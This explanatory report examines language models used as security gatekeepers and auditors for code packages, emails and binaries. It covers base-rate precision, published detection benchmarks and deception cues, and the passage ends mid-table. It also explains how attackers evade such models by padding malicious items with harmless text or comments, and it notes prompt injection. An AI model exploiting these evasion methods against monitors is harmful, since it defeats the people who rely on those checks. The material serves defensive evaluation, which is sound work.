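# Language models as security auditors and content gatekeepers, and how benign padding defeats them

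## What does a language model do when it guards a system, and what would make it reliable?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which text comes next. The training material ranges from web pages and literature to conversations and source code (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*), so the same model can read an email, a script or a server log. Companies increasingly use such models to judge submitted items. The model reads an item and returns a judgement such as "benign" or "malicious", and a program or a person acts on it.

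The main attraction of using language models as guards is that they save labour. A company's security operations centre, which watches for attacks, receives more alerts than its analysts can examine. Habibzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of the centre's budget goes on staff. IT Brew cites a 2026 report by the email security company Mimecast in which 55% of surveyed organisations used AI to detect threats, up from 46% a year earlier. AI here includes more than language models, so the share that relies on a language model's verdict is presumably smaller.

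### Tokens, context windows and truncation

To get a verdict, the operator's software joins its own instructions ("decide whether this script is abusive") to the item being checked. It splits the combined text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) equates 2,000 tokens with roughly 1,500 words. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the software searches that answer for the verdict.

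The model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's text in one stream, and models struggle to tell commands from data, as Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) note in *Chasing Shadows*. This allows prompt injection, in which someone puts text inside the item to steer the model. The model's answer is also free text, and nothing guarantees that it contains a usable verdict.

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When an item is longer than that, the software truncates it, and the model never receives the rest. Evertz and colleagues counted the tokens in each function in three standard collections of functions with known security flaws. In one collection, 42% of the flawed functions did not fit in a 512-token window, and in another, 65% did not. Eight of the fifteen papers on vulnerability detection that they reviewed had used at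 least one model with a window of that size or smaller. In one real case, an integer overflow catalogued as CVE-2014-2669, the faulty line lies outside the 512-token window, so no model with that window can find the flaw.

Windows have grown much larger since those models. The ones in Cloudflare's 2026 test held between 376 kilobytes and 2.8 megabytes of code, but the largest script was 6.3 megabytes, and Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of its 100 scripts to make them fit. A larger window also doesn't prevent dilution, in which a signal inside the window can get lost among everything around it.

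### Gatekeepers and auditors

The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the verdict is used. A gatekeeper's verdict blocks or admits an item. An auditor reports what is wrong with an item and may or may not have the power to block it. The two jobs need different tests. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) separates the verdict on a whole package from the identification of particular indicators inside it. A gatekeeper can work with only the verdict, but an auditor's report is of little use unless it identifies the indicators.

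Microsoft uses LLMs as email gatekeepers. Chitrakar (2024), in *Microsoft Ignite*, announced that Defender for Office 365 had begun using them to read messages for the sender's intent and filter out malicious ones before delivery. The target was business email compromise, a kind of fraud that relies on the message's text instead of a link or attachment, for instance to persuade an employee to pay a false invoice. According to Microsoft's documentation, large and small language models classify threats together with other machine-learning models.

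Package registries, the public stores from which developers download code, can give a model more influence over which packages users can download. ClawHub distributes "skills", which are add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported in February that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, now scans every skill published there. According to OpenClaw, software computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If no analysis exists, the software uploads the files, and Code Insight, an LLM-based tool, reads the whole package and summarises what the code does. A "benign" verdict approves the skill automatically, "suspicious" attaches a warning, and "malicious" immediately blocks the download. OpenClaw warns users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

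Cloudflare's customers can upload small programs, called Workers, that run on Cloudflare's machines, and an automated pipeline audits them. Of the 100 confirmed bad Workers in Cloudflare's test, 52% served phishing, 35% were proxies or tunnels, and the rest were file hosting or streaming abuse. Cloudflare's separate detector for web scripts uses a graph neural network to screen every script for malicious patterns in the structure of its code. An LLM then reviews only the scripts that the network flags, and its "benign" verdict overrides the flag. An LLM error therefore can't create a new false alarm, but it can release a malicious script that the network had caught.

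Code review is the fourth setting. Developers at Datadog, which makes monitoring software, submit nearly 10,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) a week. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) describes a system that reads each change, labels it benign or malicious, gives a written reason and alerts security engineers. The system is an auditor because it reads changes after developers have merged them, so a "malicious" verdict starts an investigation rather than blocking the merge.

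A setting can determine whether a model only comments on code or also helps approve it. GitHub's documentation described Copilot, its coding assistant, as a reviewer that could comment on a change but not approve or block it. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators may let Copilot's approval count towards the number a change needs before merging. The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval. When the option is on, Copilot's approval can count towards merging a change that contains a backdoor it missed.

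### Malicious intent and accidental vulnerability

A vulnerability, such as the integer overflow above, is a mistake in code that an attacker can exploit. Malicious code does what its author intended, so it need not contain a bug for a reviewer to find. Lamb and colleagues recount an attack on tj-actions, a widely used component for automated software builds, in which the attacker used a stolen access token to insert a malicious script. The script, which contained no bug, read secrets from the build machine's memory and printed them in its logs.

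Finding malicious code is in one way harder than finding vulnerabilities, because the same action can be innocent or hostile. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a legitimate change to a permissions model, which can look indistinguishable from abuse. The reviewer has to weigh who made the change and whether the code fits its stated purpose. Attackers also have a reason to disguise their code, unlike programmers who make mistakes. The tj-actions attacker encoded the link to the payload and made the commit look like the work of a well-known update bot. A model's record at finding vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence of how well it will detect malicious code.

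### Error rates when attacks are rare

Four measures recur below. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, and the malicious items it misses are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, which is what the person reading the alerts notices. Coverage is the share of submitted items that the detector analyses.

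Suppose that 1,000,000 items arrive and 0.1% of them, 1,000 items, are malicious. A detector with a 95% detection rate flags 950 of these. Its false-positive rate is 1%, which sounds modest, but 999,000 items are harmless, so it flags 9,990 of those as well. Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 are true, a precision of about 8.7%. The staff see more than ten false alarms for each real one, and 50 malicious items have gone through anyway. In general, if *p* is the malicious share of all items, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

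$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

When *p* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*. In the example, perfect detection would raise precision only to 9.1%, while lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 48.7%.

Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would keep responding. His evidence on how many false alarms people tolerate came from power stations, mills and ships, because no one had tested this in computer security.

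The 0.1% in the example is close to the share of malicious packages found on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial there in which a detector screened 91,949 packages and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, about 0.1% of the total, not counting any it missed. Tuned to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it produced two false alarms a day, so a little over half of its alarms were real. A higher rate can be acceptable when there are fewer packages to screen. In a second trial, a software company screened only 1,596 packages over the same number of days and could accept a false-positive rate of 10%, because that came to little more than one false alarm a day.

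Vendors often publish accuracy instead, the share of all verdicts that are correct. The detector in the worked example is 99.0% accurate. A program that flags nothing at all would be 99.9% accurate on the same items. Chitrakar gives 99.995% for Microsoft's filter, and Cohen (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*, gives 99.9998% for its extension to phishing in general. Neither states a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so the figures do not tell a customer how many bad messages arrived. Lamb and colleagues are more forthcoming. On a test set of hundreds of changes they report accuracy above 99.3%, but also balanced accuracy above 93.5%, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless items that the system correctly passes. That second figure is compatible with a detection rate as low as 87%. (Their false-positive rate of 0.03% probably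 comes from other data, since a single false alarm among a few hundred changes would already exceed it several times over.)

### When an opponent chooses the input

All of these rates are averages over some collection of items, and they predict future performance only if nobody chooses new items to evade the detector. Suppose the 50 missed items in the example are all very long. An attacker who works this out will send only very long items, and the 95% detection rate, though correctly measured, will not apply to them. The defender therefore has to handle every kind of item, because an attacker needs only one kind that gets through.

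Attackers can also try again. VirusTotal (2026) describes a single ClawHub publisher with 314 skills, offered as finance trackers, social media tools and so on, all of which Code Insight had identified as malicious. The detector succeeded, but the number of skills also shows how little effort each attempt takes. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. Near-copies of a skill that the scanner has caught will mostly fail too, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this calculation suggests. ClawHub shows the scan result on every skill's page with a link to the full report, which helps users but presumably also helps a publisher find out why the last version was caught. LLMs further reduce the effort of repeated attempts, and Hamsen, Serrania and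 Tafani-Dereeper write in *When an AI agent came knocking* that attackers have begun to use them in attempts on open-source projects like Datadog's.

### Three demands on a reliable guard

A model that guards a system should be accurate on ordinary items, and its detection and false-positive rates should be reported separately. These figures apply only to the model version tested. Evertz and colleagues ran the same hate-speech detector on different versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy fell from 89% with one version to 77% with a later one, while the detection rate halved from 82% to 41%. Looking only at accuracy would have hidden most of this decline, and the name "GPT-4" is not enough to identify which version a detector is using.

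The verdict should also stay the same when an attacker adds material, because a malicious script with a thousand harmless lines around it is still malicious. Measuring this requires testing the same item with and without the additions, as Cloudflare did with 23 variants of each script. IT Brew reports that phishers have started to hide long harmless texts in their emails, although the researchers who noticed the tactic had not seen it succeed.

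The last requirement is that the system around the model behaves safely when no verdict comes back. A system that admits the item in that case fails open, and one that holds it back fails closed. OpenClaw's announcement specifies an action for "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious" verdicts, but none for a scan that returns nothing. Published detection rates can also hide this gap. In Cloudflare's test, some models returned garbled text or refusals when a script contained very many added comments, and Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from some of its rates. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a deployed system still has to admit those items or hold them back. If a detector catches 95% of the malicious items it analyses, but analyses only 90% of submissions and admits the rest, it stops 85.5% of malicious items, assuming they are as likely to be analysed as other submissions.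 It stops fewer if attackers can cause their own items to go unanalysed.

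## How well do language models detect malicious code and messages that are not disguised for them?

Accuracy on ordinary items is the easiest to measure of the qualities a guard needs, and most published tests measure it. An item counts as ordinary if it wasn't built specifically to mislead a language model, even if it is code that an attacker has scrambled to confuse scanners and human readers.

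### The case for a language model

Traditional scanners look for signatures, which are fixed strings or patterns that appeared in earlier attacks. Checking for signatures is quick but doesn't take the program's purpose into account. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two Python packages. One handles images, and the other reads the computer's list of user accounts and sends it to an outside website. Both use the same standard functions to encode data and build web requests, and three well-known scanners wrongly flagged the image package. An LLM can compare what the code does with what the package is supposed to do. Encoding images fits the purpose of an image tool, but hardly any package has a reason to send the account list to an outside website.

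LLMs can also explain a verdict, a use that Habibzadeh and colleagues suggest for security alerts. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, point out that analysts who face hundreds or thousands of alerts can confirm one faster if they see why it is probably right. The explanation also helps them remove the attacker and close the security gap afterwards, but both benefits depend on the explanation being true.

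The most ambitious claim is that language models might detect new attacks. Someone has to study an attack before writing a rule for it, but a model trained on a lot of code and security writing might recognise a variation that no rule describes. Tests on software packages partly support this claim.

### Software packages

In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) built IntelGuard, a detector that gives the model a library of past cases. To build this library, they collected 8,024 web pages from 22 security sources, kept the 4,420 that analysed malicious code in some depth, and used an LLM to extract the code fragments and the analysts' explanations.

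To check a new package, IntelGuard finds every call to a sensitive function, such as one that opens a network connection, reads a file or runs a command. It then traces backwards from each call to collect the code that supplies its data and the conditions under which it runs. For each resulting slice of code, IntelGuard retrieves the most similar malicious cases, and GPT-4.1-mini classifies the slice as malicious or not. If any slice is classified as malicious, IntelGuard flags the whole package.

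On 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless packages from PyPI, IntelGuard detected 98.5% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones. On about 2,000 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, the rates were 97.7% and 0.2%. The best rival on PyPI was a version of MalGuard, a machine-learning detector that doesn't use an LLM for its verdict. It detected only 89.6% but raised one false alarm to IntelGuard's five. SocketAI, which asks an LLM about each file without a library of cases, detected 87.1% on PyPI and only 43.6% on npm. (The researchers ran SocketAI with two small models, so a larger one might do better.)

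Attackers often obfuscate their code, scrambling it so that it still runs but is hard to read. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues obfuscated 1,041 malicious and 1,019 harmless PyPI packages with a program that renames variables, reorders code and encodes strings. IntelGuard's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.5%. Accuracy fell by 9 points for the best MalGuard version, 6 for SocketAI and 23 for one older machine-learning detector, but it did not fall for GuardDog, Datadog's rule-based scanner.

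The accuracy figure overstates how well IntelGuard did. Its detection rate barely changed, at 97.3%, but its published precision implies about 44 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 4.3%, which is nearly nine times the rate on ordinary packages.

Without the library of cases, models did much worse on the obfuscated packages. GPT-4o-mini missed 85% of the malicious ones. GPT-4o made the opposite error and flagged 62% of the harmless ones as malicious.

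The companion study, *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, has the same lead author and tests a related system called PyGuard. Guo and colleagues ran four existing scanners over 18,137 PyPI packages and collected the code they flagged, rightly or wrongly, along with malicious code they missed. GPT-4.1 reduced each piece to a sequence of simple actions, such as opening a connection and then running a command. Software then selected 304 sequences that separate malicious from harmless code. If a new package contains a sequence that occurred only in malicious code or only in harmless code, PyGuard classifies the package immediately. Otherwise, an LLM compares the code with similar past cases.

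The study tested PyGuard on three sets of packages: some held back from the original collection, some newer, and some obfuscated with the same program as in the IntelGuard test. It lists 2,394, 1,001 and 1,019 harmless packages in these sets, respectively. The table gives the detection rate, then the number of false alarms.

| Detector | Held-back packages | Newer packages | Obfuscated packages |
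|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog (rules) | 94.4%, 141 | 68.1%, 69 | 81.5%, 25 |
| SocketAI (LLM) | 88.1%, 161 | 80.7%, 153 | 87.4%, 198 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 98.4%, 115 | 78.8%, 30 | 98.8%, 637 |
| PyGuard | 99.1%, 2 | 94.1%, 5 | 99.0%, 25 |

Using GPT-4.1 alone is roughly equivalent to a company asking a model for a verdict. On newer packages it beat GuardDog by about ten points, which is some evidence that a model can recognise attacks that the rules don't cover. But its detection rate was almost 20 points lower than on the older packages. Attackers may have changed their methods, or the model's training data may have already contained some of the older packages or reports about them.

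The held-back packages also make an easy test for PyGuard. Attackers release packages in batches with identical code, and the 8,543 malicious packages in the study's first part contained only 2,283 distinct malicious fragments. If researchers split such a collection by package, copies of the same fragment are likely to fall on both sides of the split, so the detector is tested on code it has effectively seen before.

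The newer packages are a better guide, although the figures for them are not fully consistent. PyGuard's 49 misses and 94.1% detection rate imply about 840 malicious packages, but the study lists 1,097. IntelGuard's own test on newer packages is more convincing. Guo and colleagues tested it on 959 malicious packages published after January 2025, at least six months after the model's training data ended, and it detected 98.75% of them. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 2% of the harmless packages in that test, four times the rate in the main test.

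PyGuard missed 19 of the held-back packages because it gave the model only each package's Python code, and the malicious code was not there. Eight packages imported another package that contained it, six fetched it from elsewhere when they ran, and five kept it in non-Python files. A better model would not have helped with any of these.

PyGuard has results from live use, which are rarer than test results. Between March and June 2024, it screened 8,249 new packages on PyPI and flagged 233, of which 219 were malicious packages not yet listed in public databases. At most 14 of the alarms were false, so precision was at least 94%. However, the confirmed attacks made up 2.7% of the packages screened, compared with about 0.1% in the PyPI trial described earlier. If all 14 alarms were false, precision at that lower share would be about a third. In 2025, IntelGuard found 54 unreported malicious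 packages on PyPI, 30 of which others removed before the researchers could report them. Neither run gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many malicious packages the tools missed.

### Phishing messages

Language models ought to be good at detecting phishing, because much of the deception is in the wording. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical message into an invented situation, a request to act, pressure to comply, and a link or other means of doing what is asked. Everything except the link is ordinary prose. A signature-based filter can recognise a previously reported link, but it has little to match in a message that only asks an employee to pay an invoice.

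For the reasons given earlier, Microsoft's accuracy figures for its email filters don't show how well language models detect undisguised malicious messages. Chen and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether detectors remain accurate when the way phishing is written changes. They benchmark five academic and five industrial detectors on phishing that attackers could produce with LLMs. They cite an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI use. This matters for future tests because a filter that does well on an old collection of clumsy, human-written scams may do worse on current ones.

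A useful test also has to include harmless mail, because a filter that flags everything scores 100% on a collection of only phishing. The harmless mail should include genuine password resets, bank alerts and payment reminders, since these most resemble phishing. Using just newsletters and lunch invitations would make the test too easy.

### Compiled programs

Much commercial software is distributed as a binary, a file of machine instructions that lacks most of the names and structure of the source code. Analysts use a decompiler to reconstruct an approximate and often confusing version of the source.

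In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can find backdoors, which are hidden ways in for an attacker, in compiled programs. They added backdoors to four open-source network programs and compiled them. LLM agents (models that can run tools and act on the results) then searched the binaries with free decompilers. In most tasks, the agent had to locate the backdoor as well as detect it.

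Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49% of the tasks, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. The backdoors were not sophisticated, and the researchers thought a skilled human could find them relatively easily. They also left out programs written in Go because the free decompilers could not handle them, so the tasks favour programs on which the tools work.

On clean binaries, the models falsely reported backdoors or other problems 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues expect a practical detector to do so less than 0.001% of the time. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro described in detail how a server would run commands passed to it through a certain setting, but the source code does not do this. Such a report is probably worse than a bare "malicious" verdict, because an analyst has to work through a plausible technical argument before rejecting it.

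Detection rates vary widely between models. Quesma, which created the benchmark, ranks 26 models in *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* Gemini 3.1 Pro finds 49% of the backdoors, the same as Opus 4.6, but raises false alarms on 17% of clean files. GPT-5.2-Codex finds 46% with no false alarms at its highest reasoning setting, but only 9% at its default setting. GPT-5.4, a later model, finds just 18% even at its highest setting, so a newer version is not necessarily better at detection.

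The result with no false alarms is encouraging, but it is based on few files. The benchmark has 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean binaries. Even a model that made no errors on 30 clean files could plausibly have a false-positive rate as high as 10%.

In the benchmark, Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It listed the components able to run system commands, noticed a library among them, and decompiled the function responsible. It was helped by the function's suspicious name, which had survived in the library. In another program, the researchers had added seven lines that run any command that arrives in a certain kind of network message. Opus 4.6 located the function and the command, but dismissed it as the program's normal script handling without checking where the command came from.

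Another benchmark, SRE-Bench, supports the same conclusion, although it tests whether models understand programs rather than whether they can judge them malicious. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced it with 19 programs that experts wrote and protected against analysis. The programs are private, so they cannot have appeared in any model's training data. Columbia DAPLab reports that the best of five frontier models scored 61.4% on average and fully solved 31.5% of the programs.

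Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that maps the structure of a binary, examines it function by function with decompilers and other tools, and records the evidence for each claim. A separate validator checks the final report against that record. On a public collection of Windows drivers, the agent detected 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. It also produced a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking one sample from an advanced attack group, before any human or other automated analyst at Microsoft had done so for that sample.

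The harder test used nearly 4,000 files that were newer than the models' training data and that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify. Ire detected 26% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign ones, with a precision of 0.89. The precision formula given earlier implies that roughly 55% of all the files were malicious, as were nearly half of those Ire did not flag.

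Ire could still be valuable to an analyst with a queue of such files, since most of its alarms are right and no other tool had caught these files. But it would be useless as a gatekeeper for them, because its "benign" verdict is little better than a coin toss. Microsoft's project page *Project Ire*, still online in August 2026, gives the driver results but omits the harder test, and describes the system's inclusion in Defender as still to come.

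### Why binaries are hard

Raff and colleagues argue that these difficulties are inherent in static analysis, which means judging a program from its file without running it. Three of the five authors work for CrowdStrike, which sells malware detection, so they know the practical problems well but also have an interest in how hard detection looks.

The first difficulty in checking software with an LLM is its size. A single video game can exceed 40 gigabytes, more than twice the size of a reduced-resolution copy of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million images. An LLM of the usual design compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the number of comparisons.

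The order of the instructions is also a problem. Related statements in prose usually stand near each other, but a program constantly jumps between places in the file, so consecutive steps can lie far apart and neighbouring instructions may be unrelated. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Raff and colleagues cite work in which models of this type also did poorly on web addresses, which are short.

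An experienced analyst needs hours to weeks to examine one binary in detail, compared with 1 to 16 minutes for a radiologist reading a scan, and experts can still disagree about whether the binary is malicious. Collections of labelled files are therefore small or out of date. Copyright also prevents researchers from sharing most commercial software, so they often take harmless examples from open-source projects, which may differ from the programs that customers run. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a detector tuned to last year's benchmark may have learned features that attackers have since dropped.

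The argument about size is strongest against a model that has to read the whole file. An agent with a decompiler can examine a few functions and ignore the rest, and Raff and colleagues consider tools a promising direction. They cite a Cisco study in which agents spent 46 minutes on one fairly simple piece of malware, which is faster than an expert but far too slow for a gatekeeper that handles billions of items a day. The agent also has to choose the right functions. In the backdoor benchmark, agents often decompiled functions at random or searched for obvious keywords, and some filled their context windows with harmless library code and never reached the backdoor.

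### How far the numbers can be trusted

About half of the items in the package tests and in both of Microsoft's tests were malicious. A balanced set measures detection efficiently, but the resulting precision doesn't carry over to a registry where one package in a thousand is malicious. There, IntelGuard's 0.5% false-positive rate would lower its precision from 99.5% to about 16%. That rate is uncertain because it comes from five errors on 1,000 packages. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, which in such a registry would mean between two and twelve false alarms for each malicious package.

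The results also depend on which harmless packages are used. IntelGuard's came from the 5,000 most downloaded on each registry. The PyGuard study made a similar choice, arguing that popular packages cause more false alarms than random ones, which would make the test stricter. But a model may pass a popular package because the package was in its training data, which can't happen with a new upload. PyGuard wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of the popular packages and 0.5% of the random recent ones.

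The evidence is best for Python and JavaScript packages. Tests on these packages report both rates and include material newer than the model, and live use provides some support for the results. But most of the good results come from two systems that select the code and supply past cases, and the plain models in the same studies were much less reliable. The teams behind the two systems also overlap, so a test by outsiders would be more useful than a small improvement in the reported results. For changes to a company's own code, the evidence described earlier comes from Datadog, which built the system it tested.

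For binaries, Microsoft's results on hard files and the backdoor benchmark both show that a model's "benign" verdict is weak evidence that a file is safe, at least for the models tested up to early 2026. Of the three categories, the evidence is weakest for phishing, because Microsoft's published figures show neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate.

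## Can wording alone show that a message is meant to deceive?

A deception cue is a feature of wording that a reader takes as evidence of deception. People who rely on such cues assume that lying takes different mental work from telling the truth and that the difference shows in the text. A liar has to invent details, keep the story consistent and avoid claims that someone could check, so a lie might contain fewer details, more hedging or more appeals to authority.

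### Cues to lying

Psychologists disagree about where the traces come from. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes seven theories. The oldest, Ekman's leakage approach, looks for suppressed emotions in a liar's face and behaviour, so it is little help with an email. The verifiability approach concerns words, and predicts that honest people offer details that someone could check, because they want to be vindicated, while liars offer details that nobody can check. Levine's truth-default theory is more sceptical about cues. It holds that people tell the truth most of the time and believe each other by default, and that evidence and confessions are the best ways to expose a lie.

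Each cue is weak by itself. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, convert earlier findings into accuracy on an equal mix of true and false statements, where guessing gives 50%. Let *g* be the gap between the average honest and the average deceptive statement on some cue, measured in standard deviations. The best cut-off lies halfway between the two averages, so

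$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(g/2)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Single cues that software counts with word lists have a gap of about 0.26, which gives 55.2%. The presence of checkable details has a gap of 0.49 and gives 59.7%. An accuracy of 95% would require a gap of about 3.3. Combining several cues helps, but an earlier analysis put the theoretical limit at about 68%.

### The accuracy ceiling

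Loconte and colleagues then asked how well software does when it combines whatever cues it can find. They reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research, covering 6,136 models, and pooled the results of the 3,653 models that were reported in enough detail. The average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). Methods in which trained people score statements by hand reach 70% or 71%. Because such different methods reach similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues infer a ceiling of 70–75%.

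Individual models scored well above and below the average, so the average alone doesn't show a limit on how well models can do. Better evidence for a limit is that newer kinds of models have barely improved on older ones. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Loconte and colleagues found that transformer models such as BERT, an earlier and smaller kind of language model, beat simple statistical models by 3.5 percentage points, while LLMs did 1.2 points worse than the simple models. However, the LLM results come from only 12 reports, mostly of models that researchers had prompted rather than trained for the task, and the review covers work only up to the end of 2025.

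This is partly because researchers often don't know which statements are lies. Only 12.5% of the reports used statements whose truth someone could fully verify. In another 38%, researchers told participants to lie or be honest but had little control over what they actually wrote. In 26%, they inferred whether statements were lies from other evidence, such as a court's decision or an observer's impression. If some of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will appear to make mistakes.

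The choice of data can also make a detector look better than it is. A quarter of the reports used hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers. A model can do well on these by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a separate dataset, and accuracy there was 4.7 points lower on average. In some earlier studies, accuracy fell to chance when a detector trained on one kind of lie was tested on another.

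Even 74.4% accuracy would be far too low for an email gatekeeper. If 1% of incoming mail were phishing and the detector classified 74.4% of both phishing and honest mail correctly, it would raise about 34 false alarms for every phishing message it caught.

### Giving a model the theory

A language model might detect lies better if it could consult the research on lying. Markowitz and Levine built a searchable library for each of the seven theories, using 50 publications in total. For each statement, software retrieved the six most relevant passages from one library and added them to the model's instructions. Four models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating at a trivia game. Each model judged every statement under each theory, with and without the passages, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

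The models were right 54.5% of the time with passages from the literature and 54.6% without them, so adding the passages to a short summary of the theory didn't improve accuracy. But the instructions included that summary in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the summary itself helps.

The choice of theory changed how readily the models believed people. About half of the statements were true, but the models judged 32.2% of all statements truthful under the verifiability approach and 88.1% under truth-default theory. Average accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8% for all seven theories. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when the text contained too little evidence. Similarly, telling an email filter to be alert to deceit may make it flag more messages without making it better at separating honest messages from dishonest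 ones.

These scores are much lower than the pooled 74.4%, probably because most of the pooled models were trained on labelled statements, often from the same collection as the test statements. Markowitz and Levine gave their models no examples. Asking a general-purpose model about an unfamiliar email is more like their experiment than like most of the pooled ones.

### Cues to a known scam

Language models detect phishing much better than they detect lies. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) reports accuracy above 95% for larger models. In one example, the model's explanation lists a threat to suspend the recipient's account within 24 hours as evidence of malicious intent.

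This threat is suspicious because many earlier scams combined a threat, a short deadline and a demand to log in or pay. A model that has seen enough of them can recognise another without detecting anything about the writer's state of mind. A false hotel review has no such pattern, since it asks the reader for nothing and looks much like a true one. A model can therefore be highly accurate on phishing and near chance on lies, so a company shouldn't take high accuracy on phishing as evidence that the model can detect dishonesty.

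Scam patterns help identify deceptive messages as long as attackers keep using them and honest senders mostly don't. But honest senders have always used some of them. For example, a shop may announce that its sale ends tonight, and a tax office may cite its legal powers and set a deadline for payment.

### Phishing written by language models

Clumsy English was a convenient but unreliable sign of fraud, and attackers can now have a language model write or rewrite their messages. According to studies that Chen and colleagues review, these messages contain fewer spelling and grammar mistakes, and their vocabulary and sentence lengths are closer to those of legitimate business writing.

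Persuasive wording is also becoming a weaker sign of deception. Chen and colleagues scored messages for pairs of persuasion techniques, such as authority combined with scarcity (the suggestion that time or supply is running out). In human-written text, every pair scored higher in phishing than in honest messages. In machine-written text, only two pairs did, by very small margins, and twelve scored higher in honest messages. Language models made phishing more persuasive, but for most pairs they increased persuasion in honest text even more. If companies draft their reminders and newsletters with these models, ordinary mail will probably look more like phishing used to.

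Nine of the ten detectors in Chen and colleagues' benchmark did worse on machine-written messages than on human-written ones. The two collections also differed in other ways, so a fairer test used the same 1,600 phishing messages, rewritten by different methods. The benchmark uses a correlation score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. SecureNet, the best academic detector, scored 0.74 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms and 0.46 when a model rewrote the messages more freely, although their purpose had not changed. The freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and the best commercial detector missed were about 15 percentage points less likely to contain explicit urgency than those they caught, and 36 to 38 points less likely to mention logins or accounts.

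Attackers can use language models to personalise messages as well as polish them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares real phishing with messages that models wrote using people's public social media posts. Personal details appeared in 75–92% of the machine-written messages, depending on the model, but in only 8.6% of the real targeted ones. The study attributes the advantage of its messages mainly to this context rather than to fluent writing. Such details are a particular problem for the verifiability approach, because a fact copied from a public profile is true and easy to check, and so would count as a sign of honesty.

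Personal details can also give an attacker away. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The model received up to four levels of information, from the workplace alone to a coworker's name and a shared project. With each level, the odds that participants said they would open the link rose by 28%. Participants knew the emails were simulated, so this doesn't predict how often people would click in a real inbox. Details that matched a participant's work made a message more credible, while details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to email raised suspicion. A filter that sees only the text can't spot a wrong detail because it doesn't have the facts to check it against.

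### Scams that develop over a conversation

Many scams take several messages, and the first few may ask for nothing. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can protect someone during such a conversation. They constructed 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. After each message from the supposed landlord or agent, the model had to identify what was wrong and choose whether the renter should continue, verify something, be warned or stop.

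The scams failed in one of four ways:

- The contact had no authority to act for the landlord or company.
- The contact had no control over the particular property.
- The renter had too little independent evidence to proceed.
- The contact and property were genuine, but the payment or documents were to go through an unauthorised channel.

Xu and colleagues wrote every case, honest or fraudulent, in three styles (openly suspicious, neutral and professional) while keeping the facts the same. Some honest landlords therefore pressed for a quick answer, while some fraudulent ones were patient and professional. A model that judged by tone would flag some of the honest landlords and miss some of the fraudulent ones.

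The five models differed greatly. The table counts advice to verify, warn or stop as an intervention.

| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened in honest conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% |
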